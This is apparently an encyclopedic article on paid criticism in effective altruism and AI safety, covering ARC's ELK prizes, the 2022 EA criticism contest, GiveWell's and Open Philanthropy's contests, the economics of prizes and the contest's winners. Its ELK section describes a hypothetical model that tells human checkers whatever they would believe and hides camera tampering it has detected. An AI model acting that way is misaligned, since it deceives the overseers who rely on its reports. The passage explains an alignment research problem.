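# Paying for criticism: contests and bounties in effective altruism and AI safety

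## What has been paid for and how the schemes work

Since 2018, a handful of people and organisations in effective altruism and AI safety have offered money to anyone who could show where they were wrong. One researcher paid for criticism of his own plan, a charity evaluator paid people who found mistakes in its spreadsheets, and a group of organisers paid for criticism of a whole movement. The sums offered ranged from $500 for a ten-day event to individual prizes of $1.5 million.

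Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. They work mainly on global poverty, animal welfare and risks to humanity's survival, including the risk from advanced AI. Four EA institutions are relevant here. GiveWell estimates how much good various charities do per dollar and recommends the best; it publishes the estimates as spreadsheets called cost-effectiveness analyses. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-maker. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports local groups and the EA Forum, the website where much of the movement's debate happens. The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

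AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund described the worry that advanced systems might acquire undesirable objectives, pursue power in unintended ways and leave people with little influence over the future. An alignment proposal is a plan for preventing this. Many proposals concern systems more capable than any that existed at the time, so critics often cannot test them. Instead, they have to describe a counterexample, which is a case where developers follow the plan and it still fails. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and someone has tampered with the camera. The model's internal workings register the tampering. Its developers want it to report the tampering when they ask, so they propose to train it on answers that human checkers mark as correct. The counterexample is a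 model that learns to give whatever answer a person watching the screen would believe. The problem of getting the honest answer is called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, set out the terms of a competition on this problem in *Prizes for ELK proposals*.

### Three ways to pay a critic

In a criticism contest, judges award money to the critiques they find most valuable among those submitted by a deadline. The sponsor picks the judges and sets the question, often loosely. Critics do the work first and learn only after the deadline whether they will be paid. According to *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022), judges in the largest of these contests by number of entries were to ask how far a piece had changed their minds about something important. Entrants could not know in advance whether a critique would pass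 this test, because that depended on what the judges already believed.

A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a fault of a stated kind. A familiar example is software companies paying outsiders to report security holes. The sponsor defines the fault and usually sets the price in advance. The judge only has to confirm that the fault exists, and the sponsor then pays. Bounties depend on verifiability, meaning how easily someone other than the critic can confirm that a reported fault is real. If confirmation is easy, the critic doesn't need to trust the sponsor much.

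A retrospective prize pays for finished criticism on a question the critic chose. GiveWell gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 in this way after three of the institute's researchers argued that GiveWell had overstated the long-run benefits of deworming. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament because its staff thought the results were the best recent challenge to their views on AI. Because the money comes afterwards, it cannot have caused the work it rewards and can at most encourage later critics who hope for a similar prize.

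Actual schemes mix these arrangements. As in a bounty, ARC promised a flat $5,000 for any ELK proposal that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already described. But it also set a deadline, offered larger prizes for ideas it found promising, and kept the final decision for itself. The Future Fund put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming someone builds AI able to replace human labour by 2070, and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. This resembles a bounty because the price was posted, but payment depended on a change in the sponsor's own opinion, which no outsider can check.

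Some contests also serve partly as retrospective prizes because they accept work published before they were announced. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he accepted work published before the announcement. The Future Fund accepted only work that came after its announcement. Open Philanthropy launched its contest in March 2023 but accepted essays first published from 23 September 2022 onwards (EA Forum, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), so people who had been writing for the Future Fund's defunct competition could enter.

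How far a critic can trust the result depends more on whether the sponsor is also the target than on any of this. Christiano paid for attacks on his own ideas, picked the winners himself and warned entrants that he made no promise his decisions would be defensible. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy also judged challenges to their own conclusions. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake, so he planned a second jury of outside forecasters. In the EA contest, several organisations shared the roles. A Future Fund programme provided the money, CEA helped to run the contest, and the panel included staff of CEA and Open Philanthropy, both of which entrants were free to criticise.

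Unlike the other sponsors, AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment proposals and criticisms of them, offers prizes for criticism of other people's plans. The first $500 came from AI Safety Strategy, according to the site's funding page, *AI-Plans.com*. *Review of alignment plan critiques* shows that outside researchers scored the critiques in the December 2023 round without seeing who had written them. A sponsor like this has no plan of its own to protect, but it also can't change the plans its critics find flawed, whereas GiveWell, whatever its bias, can correct its own spreadsheet.

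### Red teaming and the two kinds of critique

Red teaming means trying to find the strongest reasonable case against a plan or claim, whatever one's own view of it. A donor is red teaming if they intend to keep funding malaria nets but spend a weekend building the best argument for stopping. The term refers to the critic's method, and the criticism can be of any depth.

Critiques can be usefully divided by depth into within-framework and foundational ones. A within-framework critique accepts a group's basic aims and methods and disputes how it carries them out. For example, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present told GiveWell that it should change several inputs to its analysis of water chlorination, which on balance made one programme look less cost-effective. They assumed that GiveWell should compare charities by cost-effectiveness and that it was broadly measuring the right things.

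A foundational critique attacks the aims, methods or assumptions themselves. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute has long argued that GiveWell should measure good by people's own reports of how well their lives are going, which could reorder even its top priorities. GiveWell's contest excluded that argument. In a comment on *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (Arjmand 2022), Plant complained that GiveWell was inviting people to "check your working" and had no interest in having its mind changed. Isabel Arjmand replied for GiveWell that narrow critiques were easier to compare and more likely to affect the funding decisions due at the end of that year. GiveWell did reward Plant for an objection within its framework, as one of the three researchers behind the deworming critique.

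Whether a criticism is foundational or internal depends on whose framework is used to judge it. Beckstead invited entrants to show that the fund's interest in AI was "a misguided sideshow", and a successful argument would have been foundational for a funder that had made AI one of its top priorities. Yet he wanted the argument to end in a probability, and a lower probability would have sent the money to a different cause. Someone who thinks that philanthropists should not base decisions on subjective probabilities at all would therefore regard the criticism as internal.

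### The main schemes

The table sets out seven schemes. "Awarded" means that the sponsor announced the prize.

| Scheme | Year | Sponsor | Target | Money | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's prize | 2018 | Paul Christiano | His own approach to alignment | $10,000 offered and awarded | No count given; 3 winners |
| ELK prizes | 2022 | ARC | Proposed solutions to ELK | $274,000 awarded | 197 |
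| EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest | 2022 | Future Fund regranting programme, with CEA's support | Ideas, organisations and practices of effective altruism | $100,000 offered; $120,000 awarded | 341 |
| Future Fund AI prize | 2022 | Future Fund | Its own forecasts about AI | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize offered; payment "very unlikely" after the bankruptcy | No count given |
| Change Our Mind Contest | 2022 | GiveWell | Its cost-effectiveness analyses | $99,500 awarded to entrants, plus the $20,000 retrospective prize | 49 |
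| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be | $225,000 awarded to entrants, plus the $75,000 retrospective prize | 135 |
| AI-Plans critique events | 2023 | AI Safety Strategy; a private donor | Other people's alignment proposals | $500 for the first event; $2,000 for the next two together | More than 40 critiques at the first event |

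A critic's prospects varied widely between schemes. GiveWell paid all 49 of its entrants, because each met its criteria and so earned at least a $500 participation payment. ARC rewarded 56 of 197 proposals, counting honourable mentions. The EA contest rewarded 31 of 341 entries, and Open Philanthropy six of 135. Prize money per entry averaged about $2,030 for GiveWell, $1,670 for Open Philanthropy, $1,390 for ARC and $350 for the EA contest. These averages are crude, because the EA contest counted any eligible forum post with the right tag, while ARC let one person send in several proposals. ARC's first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Still, someone considering a month's work on a critique in 2022 would have had good reason to examine GiveWell's spreadsheets rather than the foundations of effective altruism.

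ARC's contest mostly reversed the usual roles. Entrants proposed solutions, and ARC's researchers tried to break them. The contest is included here because proposals won money by withstanding criticism, and ARC also paid some prizes for new counterexamples. The $274,000 in ARC's row is therefore not the amount it paid to critics.

The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 to 2019 is missing from the table because it paid for new alignment research of any kind. Its prize money alone did not keep people entering. LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this discussion, lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the prize's successive rounds, and the organisers named a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time as the bottlenecks.

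### What the evidence has to settle

How much the schemes produced depends on what is counted. A judge who read 170 entries to the EA contest reported, in *What I learned from the criticism contest*, dozens of new points, but also that most people made the same points, some of which went back to 2011. Counting entries would miss this repetition, and even counting new points wouldn't show whether anybody acted on them. Changes in practice are a demanding standard but the right one, and Vaintrob and her co-organisers described them as the ultimate goal.

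Another question is whether the judges preferred critiques they could easily accept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this suspicion while the EA contest was still open. His *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* told readers to ask themselves what the announcement signalled about the work that would win. A list of winners cannot answer the question, because judges who reward whatever changes their minds will mark down both bad arguments and good arguments that they resist. Telling these apart requires the losing entries, the judges' own explanations and some knowledge of what happened later.

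The last question is whether payment changes how much criticism people write, what they write about and which conclusions they reach. *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) listed "critical" among the qualities the organisers hoped to reward. A commenter objected that this would give a writer who began unsure about some principle of effective altruism a financial reason to finish by rejecting it. The organisers agreed, and the final rules allowed a prize for an entry that checked a text and found nothing wrong. This formally removed the incentive, but it is harder to say whether entrants believed such an entry could win $20,000. Finding out would require a comparison with what people write when nobody is paying.

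## Why critics might need paying, and how payment can mislead

Unpaid critics do the work and take the risks, but most of the benefits go to other people. Suppose someone spends 40 hours checking a charity's cost-effectiveness estimate and finds a serious mistake. Donors who relied on the estimate can now give to something better, and the people their money reaches gain even more. The critic has lost a week and perhaps annoyed a possible employer. Donors want the checking done, but none has much reason to pay for it, since they will hear about the mistake anyway. Economists call something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it a public good, and they expect too little of it to be produced without a subsidy.

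Vaintrob and colleagues held the 2022 contest partly because they expected "good criticism to be undersupplied relative to its real value". They cited the blogger Dynomight's remark that checking someone else's facts brings little glory. They also thought the problem was worse among nonprofits. A firm that sells things nobody wants loses money and eventually closes, but a charity raises money from donors, who are usually not the people it serves, so it can keep going without doing those people much good. Outside critics might give charities some of the correction that firms get from prices.

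The organisers also hoped that critiques would reveal shared doubts, another benefit that is hard to charge for. Many people may privately doubt a claim while each assumes that everyone else accepts it, and one published critique can show them all that others doubt it too.

The argument applies equally to replications, literature reviews and any other research that people give away free, and the organisers conceded that much non-critical work is undersupplied too. So it supports some subsidy for criticism but doesn't show that criticism should come first. Bad criticism also burdens the people who have to answer it. Effective altruism received plenty of complaints in 2022 but little careful criticism. Paying for more criticism of the usual quality could leave everyone worse off.

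Money also can't make up for everything a critic may lose. One commenter on the announcement, QixiSail, pointed out that many decisions in effective altruism depend on personal networks, so even well-meaning critics are likely to lose some relationships. The organisers allowed anonymous entries, which helps, but an anonymous critic gives up the reputation that a good critique would have earned.

### When a prize beats a grant

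A funder who accepts the public-good argument could hire critics, give them grants or offer a prize. Salaries and grants pay for effort, so the funder has to pick the critic in advance and loses the money if the critic finds nothing. With a prize, the funder pays for results and the critics bear the risk of finding nothing.

*AI safety prizes* (Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, 2026) lists three conditions under which prizes work well. The winner should be hard to predict, because otherwise the funder could give that person a grant. A valid result should be easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof, which is usually much harder to find than to check. And the funder should want publicity and be able to get it, because prestige then draws more effort than the cash alone would.

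Economic theory adds little to this. In a literature review for Open Philanthropy, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found no consensus on when to prefer prizes to grants or patents. The policy literature's rules of thumb were that prizes suit problems with a clear goal but no clear way to reach it, and fields where the market fails to reward useful work. The market certainly neglects criticism of charities, but "show us where we are wrong" is less obviously a clear goal.

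Critical essays usually meet the first of OscarD's conditions. An organisation's regular advisers would probably have mentioned any fault they could see, so the person who finds a new one is often someone the organisation would not have thought to ask. Some evidence for this comes from science. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), summarised by Rethink Priorities, examined 166 scientific challenges on an online platform and found that people from outside a problem's field were more likely to solve it.

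But sometimes the funder can guess who the best critics are. In a comment on the post by Lizka and colleagues, John Halstead proposed paying particular philosophers from outside effective altruism, such as Michael Huemer and Richard Arneson, to critique essays on its core ideas. A commission looks better than a contest for this kind of criticism, because a funder can list the candidates in an afternoon and established philosophers have little reason to spend weeks on an essay that may earn them nothing.

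Essays often fail the second condition. Anyone can check a critic's report that a spreadsheet counts the same benefit twice, but there is no comparable check for an argument that a movement defers too much to its leaders or that its moral theory is mistaken. OscarD thought AI policy was a poor fit for prizes for much the same reason, since judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with it.

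Commenting on Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, Erich Grunewald guessed that an entry to another essay contest of that year, Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prize, took about 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge. In 1.4 hours a judge can decide whether an essay is persuasive, but can seldom check whether it is right.

Weak verification also puts critics off. Rethink Priorities considered this problem in a study of very large prizes for AI alignment, which its author described as about 16 hours' work. The study recommended questions whose solvers could produce clear evidence of success. It warned that outside researchers would not commit much time if winning meant that five alignment researchers liked the answer. Winning an essay contest depends on roughly the same kind of judgment.

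Publicity suited the 2022 organisers, who wanted to make criticism respectable as well as to collect it, but it doesn't suit a complaint about a named person or a critique that relies on confidential information. The organisers took private entries, cautioned against attacking individuals, and referred people with unpublishable complaints to a team at CEA. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the contest did least for the criticism that is riskiest to voice.

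### What an entrant could expect to earn

The 2022 contest paid $120,000 for 341 submissions, an average of about $352 each. That is less than $9 an hour for an entrant who worked 40 hours, or about $13 an hour at Grunewald's 27 hours. Entrants couldn't have calculated this in advance, because the organisers had promised only $100,000 and nobody knew how many people would enter, but a cautious entrant would have expected similarly low pay.

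People who think they are better than the average entrant will expect to earn more than the average. Expected hourly pay is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize and divided by the hours worked. An entrant who sees a 20% chance of winning a $20,000 top prize, and ignores the smaller prizes, would expect to win $4,000. For 40 hours of work, that is $100 an hour, which is more than many researchers earn. The contest could therefore seem badly paid or very well paid, depending on how likely a person thought their own essay was to win.

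A 20% chance of a top prize could not have been right for all 341 submissions, because the organisers would then have needed about 68 top prizes, costing $1.36 million. Some entrants had good reason to be confident, but a contest will also attract people who overrate their own arguments, and it may lose good critics who underrate theirs.

Risk lowers the value of the prize further. The confident entrant still has an 80% chance of winning nothing. Suppose they have $10,000 in savings and value each doubling of their wealth equally, a standard way to model caution about money. Entering is then worth as much to them as a guaranteed payment of about $2,460, or $61 an hour. Wildeford argued that people are not neutral about risk in their personal finances and shouldn't be. He advised organisers to work out what entrants can expect to earn, set prizes accordingly, offer starting capital, and spread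 money over many smaller awards. The EA contest did some of this. It had $5,000 and $1,000 prizes below the top tier, and its organisers would consider funding large projects in advance, with the advance deducted from any winnings.

This arithmetic matters little to someone who was going to write the critique anyway, since adding a tag to a forum post takes seconds and any prize is a windfall. Such people are the easiest for a contest to attract, but the contest adds little to what they produce, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much extra criticism the money bought.

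In theory, low average pay is good for the sponsor. At 27 hours each, 341 entries come to about 9,200 hours of work. If that time was worth $50 an hour, the entrants put in $460,000 worth, nearly four times what they received. Rethink Priorities guessed that large prizes for innovation typically attract between two and ten times their cash value, so a ratio of four would not be unusual. The economic historian Zorina Khan, whose work the review discusses, considers the losers' effort a social loss. That seems too harsh for essays, since a losing essay can stay online and still persuade someone, but it is fair for those that nobody reads.

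A commenter named Austin, replying to OscarD in August 2026, thought that people who like prizes overestimate the importance of a large prize pool and neglect the work of pursuing likely entrants, making it easy to take part and giving quick feedback. As evidence, he said that the book review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten had been very good at finding writers, while Open Philanthropy's highly paid essay prizes "weren't that good imo".

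This is one person's impression, but the research Rethink Priorities reviewed supports it. That research found only a weak relationship between the size of a cash prize and the innovation that followed, and several studies found that medals motivated people more than money did. Most of it concerns inventions and software, including farm machinery in Victorian England, so it is only suggestive about essays. Chris Leong also seems right in his answer to Austin that money can help a new prize acquire prestige. It is plausible that cash gets people to notice a contest, and that beyond some point the organisers would do better to spend the next $10,000 on finding critics and answering them.

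### How payment can mislead

Payment could produce more criticism and still give the sponsor a distorted picture of its own faults. This could happen in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

Payment can mislead by encouraging entrants to write for the judges' tastes. OscarD warned that where experts make a qualitative judgement, people may guess the judges' "passwords" and try to look good instead of being good. Payment can also distort the choices of a writer who has no wish to flatter the judges, for example if the writer has time for only one of two critiques. The first attacks a basic assumption and would redirect $10 million if the judges accepted it, which the writer thinks has a 5% chance of happening. The second corrects a detail affecting $1 million and has a 30% chance of being accepted. The first would redirect $500,000 in expectation and the second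 $300,000. But with a $20,000 prize, the expected winnings are $1,000 for the first and $6,000 for the second. An honest writer who needs the money would write the second, so even open-minded judges would never see the first.

The 2022 organisers partly addressed this by saying they might pay $100,000 for work likely to cause a very significant change of course. If the writer believed the first critique would win this prize whenever it persuaded the judges, its expected value would rise to $5,000, almost closing the gap. Mowshowitz doubted that money was the obstacle. Looking back on *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he wrote that effective altruism wants criticism only in "narrow friendly ways".

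A second panel with different commitments could test for this effect by scoring the same entries without seeing the first panel's results. If the two rankings had little in common, winning would depend heavily on who was judging, but that would not show that entrants had adapted to the judges. In the 2022 contest, the organisers accepted work posted from late March but named the judges only on 1 June, so earlier entrants could not have been writing for that particular panel. A shift in June towards the judges' known interests would be only weak evidence of adaptation, because the full announcement also brought in new entrants.

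Payment may also lead critics to exaggerate if they expect to be paid only for finding faults. The 2022 rules addressed this by allowing prizes for reassuring conclusions. But Fin Moorhouse, one of the organisers, wrote in a comment on the post by Lizka and colleagues that convincing negative conclusions about key claims are presumably more informative than confirmations.

Moorhouse's point is correct, and it makes the problem harder to remove. Suppose the judges are 90% sure of some claim, and an honest investigator gets the right answer nine times in ten. A report that the claim is true should raise the judges' confidence by about 9 percentage points, to about 99%, while a report that it is false should lower their confidence by 40 points, to 50%. Judges who reward whatever changes their minds will therefore pay more for bad news, even if they are fair and the rules allow prizes for good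 news.

Now suppose that a fifth of the investigators who privately conclude that the claim is true report that it is false, because that pays better. Judges who know this should still be about 73% sure of the claim after a negative report, compared with 50% if every investigator reported honestly. Exaggeration by some critics therefore weakens the evidence from honest critics too.

To detect exaggeration, one could compare how serious critics say a fault is with how serious it proves to be when checked, and see whether the gap is wider for paid critics. It would also be suspicious if hardly anyone in a contest reported that a text was sound. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge thought the contest had accidentally led people to present mere disagreements and small improvements as "capital-c Criticisms". This is an impression without a comparison group, and it concerns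 tone more than substance, but it is what one would expect if critics were inflating their findings.

Critics paid by prize also have a reason to look for faults that are quick to find, because a fixed prize doesn't rise with the hours worked. Suppose that rebuilding an organisation's model from scratch takes 200 hours and has a 20% chance of winning $20,000, an expected $20 an hour. A short critique that takes 10 hours and has a 5% chance of winning $5,000 brings in an expected $25 an hour. Short critiques are also less risky, since someone who writes 20 of them in the same 200 hours has a 36% chance of winning nothing, if the chances are independent, compared with 80% for the person who rebuilds the model. The contest allowed several entries per person, although one judge asked people not to split a single argument into many entries.

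More entrants make this worse, because each additional rival reduces the return on an extra hour of work. In another study that Rethink Priorities summarised, Boudreau and colleagues (2011) examined about 10,000 software competitions and found that limiting the number of competitors increased the effort each one made but reduced the chance of an exceptionally good solution. A large field therefore suits an organiser who wants one brilliant critique, but a few people, or an employee, would be better for checking every cell of a spreadsheet. In its quick study, Rethink Priorities made a similar case for salaries, which buy something close to full-time work, whereas a prize may buy "ten hours of optional attention".

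A rule against short entries could exclude busy experts who have only an hour to spare, and Moorhouse told QixiSail that he would much rather see unpolished ideas than nothing. To find out whether contests neglect slow work, sponsors can commission a thorough audit of something that many entrants have already criticised. If the auditor finds serious faults that took weeks to uncover and that every entrant missed, the prize was directing attention to faults that were easier to find. Sponsors can also easily ask entrants how long they spent.

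Finally, money may displace the motives that produce unpaid criticism, an effect known as crowding out. People criticise because they think it is right, enjoy an argument, or want a reputation for honesty. Once there is a prize, readers may suspect that a critic is after the money, and a critic may start to feel that someone should have paid for any work done without a prize. Some people may avoid the contest. According to *What I learned from the criticism contest*, the best criticism was never entered, because it would have been unseemly for its author to win.

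The opposite effect is also possible. Vaintrob and colleagues hoped the contest would support a culture in which people treat fair criticism of their work as good news. If it did, critics who had feared a hostile reception might have become more willing to write without pay.

One can look for crowding out by following the same writers before, during and after a contest. It would appear as a lasting fall in unpaid criticism to below the level before the contest, larger among people who had entered for money than among similar writers who had ignored the contest. A fall when the contest ends is not enough evidence, since people may only have changed the timing of their writing to fit the deadline. In March 2022 the organisers told people that they didn't have to hold back their posts until the contest opened, but added that it might make sense to wait for the final judging criteria.

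## The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest: rules, judging and winners

On 25 March 2022, three people announced on the EA Forum that they wanted to run a contest for criticism, and asked for advice before settling the rules. They were Lizka Vaintrob, the content specialist at CEA; Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute; and Joshua Teperowski Monrad, who worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving, which advises donors. They published the full rules on 1 June, took entries until 1 September and had announced the winners by October.

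The Future Fund paid for the prizes through its regranting programme, which let selected people outside the fund's staff choose grants. CEA helped with practical work such as coordinating the judges. Most entries appeared on the EA Forum, but the organisers said the forum was not a sponsor and was not liable for the prizes.

### From the draft to the final rules

In March, Lizka and colleagues listed four qualities of an ideal entry: critical, important, novel and constructive. Rose Hadshar commented that the emphasis on novelty might lead people to strain for originality and neglect useful work such as rechecking an old estimate. The organisers wrote in the final rules that novelty was welcome but not always necessary, and that they would be glad to see existing criticisms explained well to a new audience.

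Another commenter, Tyler Alterman, advised the organisers to compile the best existing critiques first so that entrants wouldn't repeat them. The organisers published a collection of guides and examples alongside the rules, and told entrants to check whether someone had already answered their argument.

The main test, whether an entry had changed a judge's mind about something important, also covered entries that left the judge much more confident in an existing belief. Vaintrob and colleagues then described seven virtues they expected the best entries to have:

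- Critical: the author questions some part of effective altruism's theory or practice, whatever the conclusion.
- Important: the issue makes a real difference to how much good the movement can do.
- Constructive and action-relevant: where possible, the author recommends a specific and realistic change.
- Transparent and legible: readers can see how the author reached the conclusion, how confident the author is and where to disagree.
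- Aware: the author has looked for existing replies and deals with them.
- Novel: the argument is new, or the author presents a familiar one in a new way.
- Focused: the author concentrates on a few arguments about particular texts, decisions or claims.

An entry could win without having all seven. The organisers said they were as interested in criticism that the movement was too cautious or conventional as in criticism that it was reckless or strange. Entrants could name up to three people who most needed to read their critique, and the organisers would try to get it to them.

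The $20,000 prizes were for winners, the $5,000 ones for runners-up and the $1,000 ones for honourable mentions. Nobody won the $100,000 prize for work likely to change the movement's course. The organisers also offered a finder's fee of 5% of the award to the first person to refer a prize-winning piece whose author had not entered it. This came to $1,000 for a $20,000 prize and $50 for an honourable mention. The fee was meant to bring in work by people outside the movement, who might never have heard of the contest.

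### How the panel judged

The panel began with 13 members, including the three organisers. Four members worked for CEA or sat on its board. Others included Zachary Robinson, the chief of staff at Open Philanthropy; an independent blogger who writes as Applied Divinity Studies; and Tan Zhi Xuan, a doctoral student in AI whose left-leaning and non-consequentialist views are unusual in effective altruism. (Consequentialists judge actions only by their results.) Nicole Ross later stepped down because of other commitments. Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai joined, partly because more entries had arrived than the organisers expected.

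Of the 341 entries, 105 came through an online form. The rest were forum posts that someone had marked with the contest's tag. Tagging was so easy that the log on the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page includes the Future Fund's launch announcement, which was not a critique. The organisers disqualified about 45 entries, usually because they predated the March cutoff. That left roughly 296, so an eligible entry had a slightly better than one in ten chance of winning a prize.

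At least two panelists scored each entry, and about 60 entries became finalists. Entries that won top prizes or were runners-up each received at least four scores. When the panel lacked the expertise to judge an entry, the organisers tried to find an outside expert. Panelists discussed disagreements where they could, but left several unresolved and gave some prizes to entries that some panelists thought little of.

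The organisers deliberately gave no panelist a veto over winners, because they thought that requiring every panelist's approval would favour uncontroversial entries. An attack on the movement's basic framework might be useless or very valuable, and they wanted it to be able to win if a few judges strongly believed it was valuable.

Panelists with a conflict of interest were supposed to step aside. Several did so for critiques of organisations they had inside knowledge of, including CEA. Every judge had a conflict over Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of the contest itself, so they could not all step aside, though at least one did.

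The panel cast nearly 800 votes, or about 2.3 per entry. Two votes for each of the 341 entries account for 682, which left fewer than 120 for a closer review of the finalists. Some honourable mentions won on only two votes. Tsai and another judge, Gavin Leech, together cast more than a quarter of all votes, compared with the seventh that two people would have cast if the 14 had split the work evenly.

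With so few readers per entry, luck could matter a good deal. Suppose judges' scores for the same entry vary as much as the true quality of different entries. If two judges score each entry, a third of the variation in average scores comes from which judges read which entries. With four judges, it falls to a fifth. Such a process can separate strong entries from weak ones, but it is unreliable for entries near the cutoff between winning $1,000 and winning nothing.

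Some judges disagreed with the panel's decisions. Leech thought it had "robbed" *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique of the movement's recruitment methods that fell just short of a prize. Tsai also singled it out. Xuan thought an entry on demographics and power within the movement should have won at least $5,000. The two entries that Leech ranked highest for changing his mind, the official test, won only $1,000 each.

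### Who won

The panel awarded $120,000 to 31 entries. Four entries by three people won $65,000 of this. Alex Bates received $25,000 for two pieces, one on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and one on handling uncertainty in such models. The organisers combined a top prize with a second prize because the two pieces covered similar ground. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing a well-known forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for an essay in moral philosophy. Seven runners-up, including Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), shared $35,000. Twenty honourable mentions received the remaining $20,000.

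The table sorts the 31 entries by what they criticised. Some could go in more than one row.

| Target | Entries | Money | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular organisations | 9 | $44,000 | On GiveWell: Alex Bates (two entries); Sam Nolan; Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant. On Open Philanthropy: Nuño Sempere; Michael Plant. On Animal Charity Evaluators: eaanonymous1234. On CEA: AnonymousEAForumAccount. On an undisclosed organisation: Nuño Sempere (private entry) |
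| Moral philosophy and decision theory | 8 | $27,000 | Lukas Gloor on population ethics; Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer on judging interventions by the value of each extra dollar; Michael Plant on moral uncertainty; Richard Pettigrew on risk aversion and extinction; David Thorstad on the value of reducing extinction risk; Eli Lifland on whether the case for doing so depends on future people; Magnus Vinding on creating happy people; Spencer Greenberg on doubting objective morality while being an effective altruist |
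| Forecasts and claims about the world | 5 | $32,000 | Jennifer Lin on AI forecasts; Haydn Belfield on arms races; Toby Crisford on whether humanity's survival so far hides past dangers; cwa on climate change; Corentin Biteau on energy shortages |
| The movement's culture and practices | 9 | $17,000 | Tyler Alterman and Michael Nielsen on effective altruism as a way of life; Abraham Rowe on critiques he wanted to read; Elizabeth Van Nostrand on vegan nutrition; Jan Kulveit on the harm money can do; AnonymousThrowAway on hiring; Zvi Mowshowitz on the contest; Helen on disillusionment; Étienne Fortier-Dubois on aesthetics |

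Critiques of culture won as many prizes as critiques of organisations but less than half as much money. To tell whether the judges undervalued critiques of culture, we would need to know how many entries of each kind lost and how good they were. The totals also depend heavily on single decisions; without Gloor's prize, the philosophers would have received $7,000 between them.

Three winners used account names that made clear they were anonymous. Two criticised organisations and the third criticised how such organisations hire, so being able to stay anonymous probably mattered to them.

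The panel also gave $1,000 to a private critique by Sempere, who had sent it directly to the organisation concerned. The judges accepted that keeping it private would lead to a better outcome. They encouraged him to report within 12 months on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if the organisation had not addressed the main claims. Researchers who find software security holes often make a similar arrangement, since the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to act.

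The forum team also funded a $1,000 prize, separate from the $120,000, for the top comment on Thorstad's entry. Nobody had entered the comment in the contest, but the organisers chose it because they thought it supplied the counterarguments that Thorstad had left out.

### Lukas Gloor on population ethics

Population ethics is about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. For example, a government might have to choose between improving the lives of its present citizens and making room for a million extra people, most of whom would be happy. Philosophers usually start with an axiology, a theory of what is good in itself (perhaps happiness), and then ask which option produces more of that good. Gloor set out to do population ethics without an axiology.

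He proposed that nothing is good in itself and that things are good when they serve someone's interests or goals. He drew on the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares creating people to making promises. You should keep the promises you make, but that doesn't mean you should make more promises in order to keep them. Similarly, it is good to meet the interests of a person who exists, but that doesn't mean you should create people in order to meet their interests.

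When the population is fixed, this gives fairly clear guidance to respect other people's goals and, if you want to do more, to help achieve them. That guidance is no longer enough when a decision determines who will exist, because the goals themselves then depend on the decision. Gloor thinks there is no objective way to combine what existing people want from the future with what possible people would want from whoever might create them.

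He therefore distinguished minimal morality from ambitious morality. Minimal morality, which he summarised as "don't be a jerk", applies to everybody. Ambitious morality is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing they can, and they must decide for themselves what that is. Gloor compared this to athletic fitness, which means different things for sprinters and marathon runners. In the government's case, one altruist might focus on people who already exist and choose to improve their lives. Another might give equal weight to possible people who would be glad to exist, and make room for the million. A third might be concerned mainly about possible people who would be miserable, and refuse to expand the population if some newcomers would suffer badly. Gloor considered all three positions defensible.

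The essay's argument depends mainly on whether anything is objectively good. Gloor had argued elsewhere that nothing is, and in this essay he added that many effective altruists are inconsistent about it. If one person wants to live forever and another does not, they would hesitate to say that one of them must be wrong, yet they tend to assume this when two people disagree about population ethics. A believer in objective value can reply that choosing a goal for your own life is different from deciding whether a million other people will exist. That seems a good reply, so the essay will mostly persuade readers who already doubt that value is objective.

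For those readers, Gloor did answer the common objection that the first altruist's position leads to absurd advice about what is best for new people. He argued that this altruist has already decided to put existing people first and so doesn't need a complete theory of what is best for new ones.

The judges praised the essay's ambition and liked that it made room for altruism without an overwhelming pressure to optimise. They also found it very abstract and at times speculative, and wanted Gloor to discuss whether presenting effective altruism this way would help people relate to it more healthily. The essay's practical implications are modest for such a radical premise. Gloor concluded that longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, survives on plausible assumptions in all but its strongest versions.

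### Haydn Belfield on imagined arms races

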